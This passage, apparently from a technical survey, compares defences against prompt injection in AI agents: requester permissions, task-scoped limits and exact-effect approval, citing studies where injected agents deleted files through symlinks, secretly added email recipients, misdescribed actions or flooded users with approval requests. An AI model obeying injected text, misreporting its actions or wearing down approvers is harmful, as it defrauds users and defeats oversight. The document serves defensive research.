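The operator must set the policy, because a manipulated model could otherwise approve its own call. ScopeGate refused the change of payout account and all 48 bad calls in a prepared test set. That set had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted the value "not a number" as an amount because it was not greater than the limit. The final version also refused 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could see why earlier attempts had failed. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main test, but ten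 are too few to estimate how often it would block real work.

The published procedure does not look up who is asking, so two employees who share an agent would have the same limits unless the operator gave each a separate policy.

### Three checks on one supplier's invoice

Besides the sender's identity, a gate can check the permissions of the person who made the request, and whether the exact action is within the current task's limit and has been approved.

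Suppose Alice logs in and asks an agent to pay the March invoice from Northwind. She is allowed to pay any approved supplier up to 10,000, but not to add suppliers. The agent has to read the invoice to learn the amount, so the software limits this task to one payment to Northwind of up to 5,000. The invoice is for 3,000 and comes from Northwind's account, but a dishonest Northwind employee has hidden instructions for the agent in it.

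| What the agent attempts | Alice's permissions | Task limit | If Alice must approve the exact action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a new supplier | Refuse | Refuse | She can see that she did not request it |
| Pay 4,000 to Southwind, another approved supplier | Accept | Refuse | She can see the wrong payee |
| Pay 4,500 to Northwind | Accept | Accept | She can catch the wrong amount if she checks the invoice |

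### The requester's own permissions

To use the requester's permissions, the gate allows an action only if both the requester and the agent have permission to perform it. The assistant with two calendars would then refuse A's request for B's appointments.

Tokens tied to a key or certificate don't do this on their own. As Gallo explains, they show that the right program is using a token, but the program may hold several tokens and pick the wrong one for the current request. Gallo's remedy is to pass a set of permissions along with the work. Let C₀ be the permissions selected for the original request and Cᵢ those available at step *i*. Each step may keep or reduce the set but never add to it:

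Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

So no later step can use a permission missing from C₀. The agent may hold permissions from several requests at once, but it must use each set only for the request it came with.

The proof is sound but short, because the rule already excludes any increase in permissions. Gallo gives no measurements and assumes a reliable way to prove that one step caused the next. Proving this is difficult when a model combines Alice's request with text from an invoice and several emails before it makes a call.

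The rule also depends on whose request the software records as the origin. In the invoice example, the work began with Alice, so the payment to Southwind uses permissions she has. Under Gallo's definition, this is still a confused deputy if we treat the Northwind employee as the requester, because the employee's text caused the agent to make a payment that the employee had no permission to make.

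The main difficulty is working out the permissions. Services describe them in different terms, so someone has to translate between them, and a translation that is too broad lets the agent do more than it should. Operators also have to list the effects each user may cause indirectly, such as the entries the compiler writes to its statistics file.

### Limits tied to the task

Gallo's scheme can also give a task fewer permissions than the requester has, because C₀ doesn't have to include all of them. Someone who can read and change a book could start a task with permission only to change it.

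Leong tested limits of this kind with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models could request file deletions in a real directory, but software outside the models held a token that allowed deletion only in one temporary folder. Correctly signed records contained hostile instructions, some targeting files inside the folder and some targeting files elsewhere. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder, and the software refused every attempt.

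In 34 of those attempts, the path appeared to be inside the folder but passed through a link that led out of it. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed all 34. Leong's gate followed the link before deciding. A task limit therefore has to apply to the file the action will affect, not just to the name in the call.

When the hostile text named a file *inside* the folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials. With a higher output-length limit, the figure rose to 36, and all of the increase came from Claude Sonnet 5. The gate followed its policy, but it could not distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the attacker wanted. Narrower permissions would reduce the possible damage, but the agent needs some freedom to do its work.

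Leong calls this a test of whether the checks work, not an estimate of how well they resist a determined attacker. The gate didn't seem to interfere much with permitted actions, since the models completed at least one permitted deletion in 120 of 150 trials, and in 144 when Leong raised the output limit.

Telling the model about the limit can help too. Boots gave the agent instructions for checking, information about the scope of its permission, and trusted results from checks on the evidence. Unauthorized requests under attack fell from 76.25% to 15%, and a gate outside the model blocked the rest. The agent still completed all 80 tasks when there was no attack. Boots did not test the three aids separately, so the scope information may not account for the whole drop.

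The main drawback of a task limit is that someone has to set it before knowing exactly what the agent will find. If it is too narrow, the agent has to stop and ask for more access. That gives operators a reason to set broad limits, which let an attacker do more. Like the budgets in AIP, ScopeGate's limit on amounts applies to each call separately, so it doesn't cap the total across calls.

### Approval of the exact effect

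A person can sometimes recognise a harmful action that falls within every limit. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if the approval covers exactly what will happen and a compromised agent can't produce it. European rules already require something similar for remote payments, where the customer's authentication code must be linked to the amount and payee.

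In their design, called Agent Step-Up, a gateway on a separate machine handles each action that needs approval:

1. The gateway turns the tool call into a complete description of its effect, including every recipient and amount.
2. It shows this description on the user's phone.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a value derived from the description.
4. The gateway carries out its stored description once. If the agent has changed the call in the meantime, the gateway refuses it.

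The description has to come from the gateway, because a manipulated agent may describe its own action falsely. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added an outsider as a blind-copy recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw only the agent's account of it, and all refused when they saw the gateway's description, which named both recipients.

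Existing software often falls short of this standard. In eight cases, Kodathala and colleagues could test whether the approved action was the one that ran, and in four of those, something else could change the action after approval. They also found that MCP's form for asking the user a question could show identical text for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another.

They then tested their design on 609 combinations of a task and a hidden attack from AgentDojo, a standard set. The first approver was a program that carefully compared the action with the task. When the agent gave a false description of its action, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if this approver saw the agent's description and 3% if it saw the gateway's. With a simulated approver that accepted the agent's explanation, the rate stayed at 54% because the gateway's display still included that explanation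 in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box lowered the rate to 5%.

Across a wider set of tests, the 15 language models refused 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's account and 98% when they saw the gateway's description. They also refused 16% of harmless actions when they saw the gateway's description, but none when they saw the agent's account. Most of these refusals occurred because the test used a placeholder such as "<report placeholder>" as the text of a message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't measure how often a busy employee would notice a wrong recipient or amount.

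The phone added no measurable protection over a description that trusted software showed on the agent's own machine. But the researchers never attacked that machine's display, which is when a separate device should help most. The phone's signature also gives others a record they can check.

Frequent approval requests can wear people down, so an agent that sends enough of them may eventually get one through. None of the seven products in which the researchers could measure this limited the number of requests within a run. The researchers' own gateway did limit them, but flooding a simulated person with requests still worked 45 to 60% of the time. An "allow similar" option reduces the number of questions, but it raised one attack's success rate from 30% to 70% with a simulated approver who sometimes approved without reading.

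The alternative is to request approval only for risky actions and leave the rest to the policy. An attacker could then split a payment into pieces small enough not to need approval. Agent Step-Up counters this by adding up recent actions. Its default policy requires a new approval once a user's agents exceed five actions or 200 dollars in ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data.
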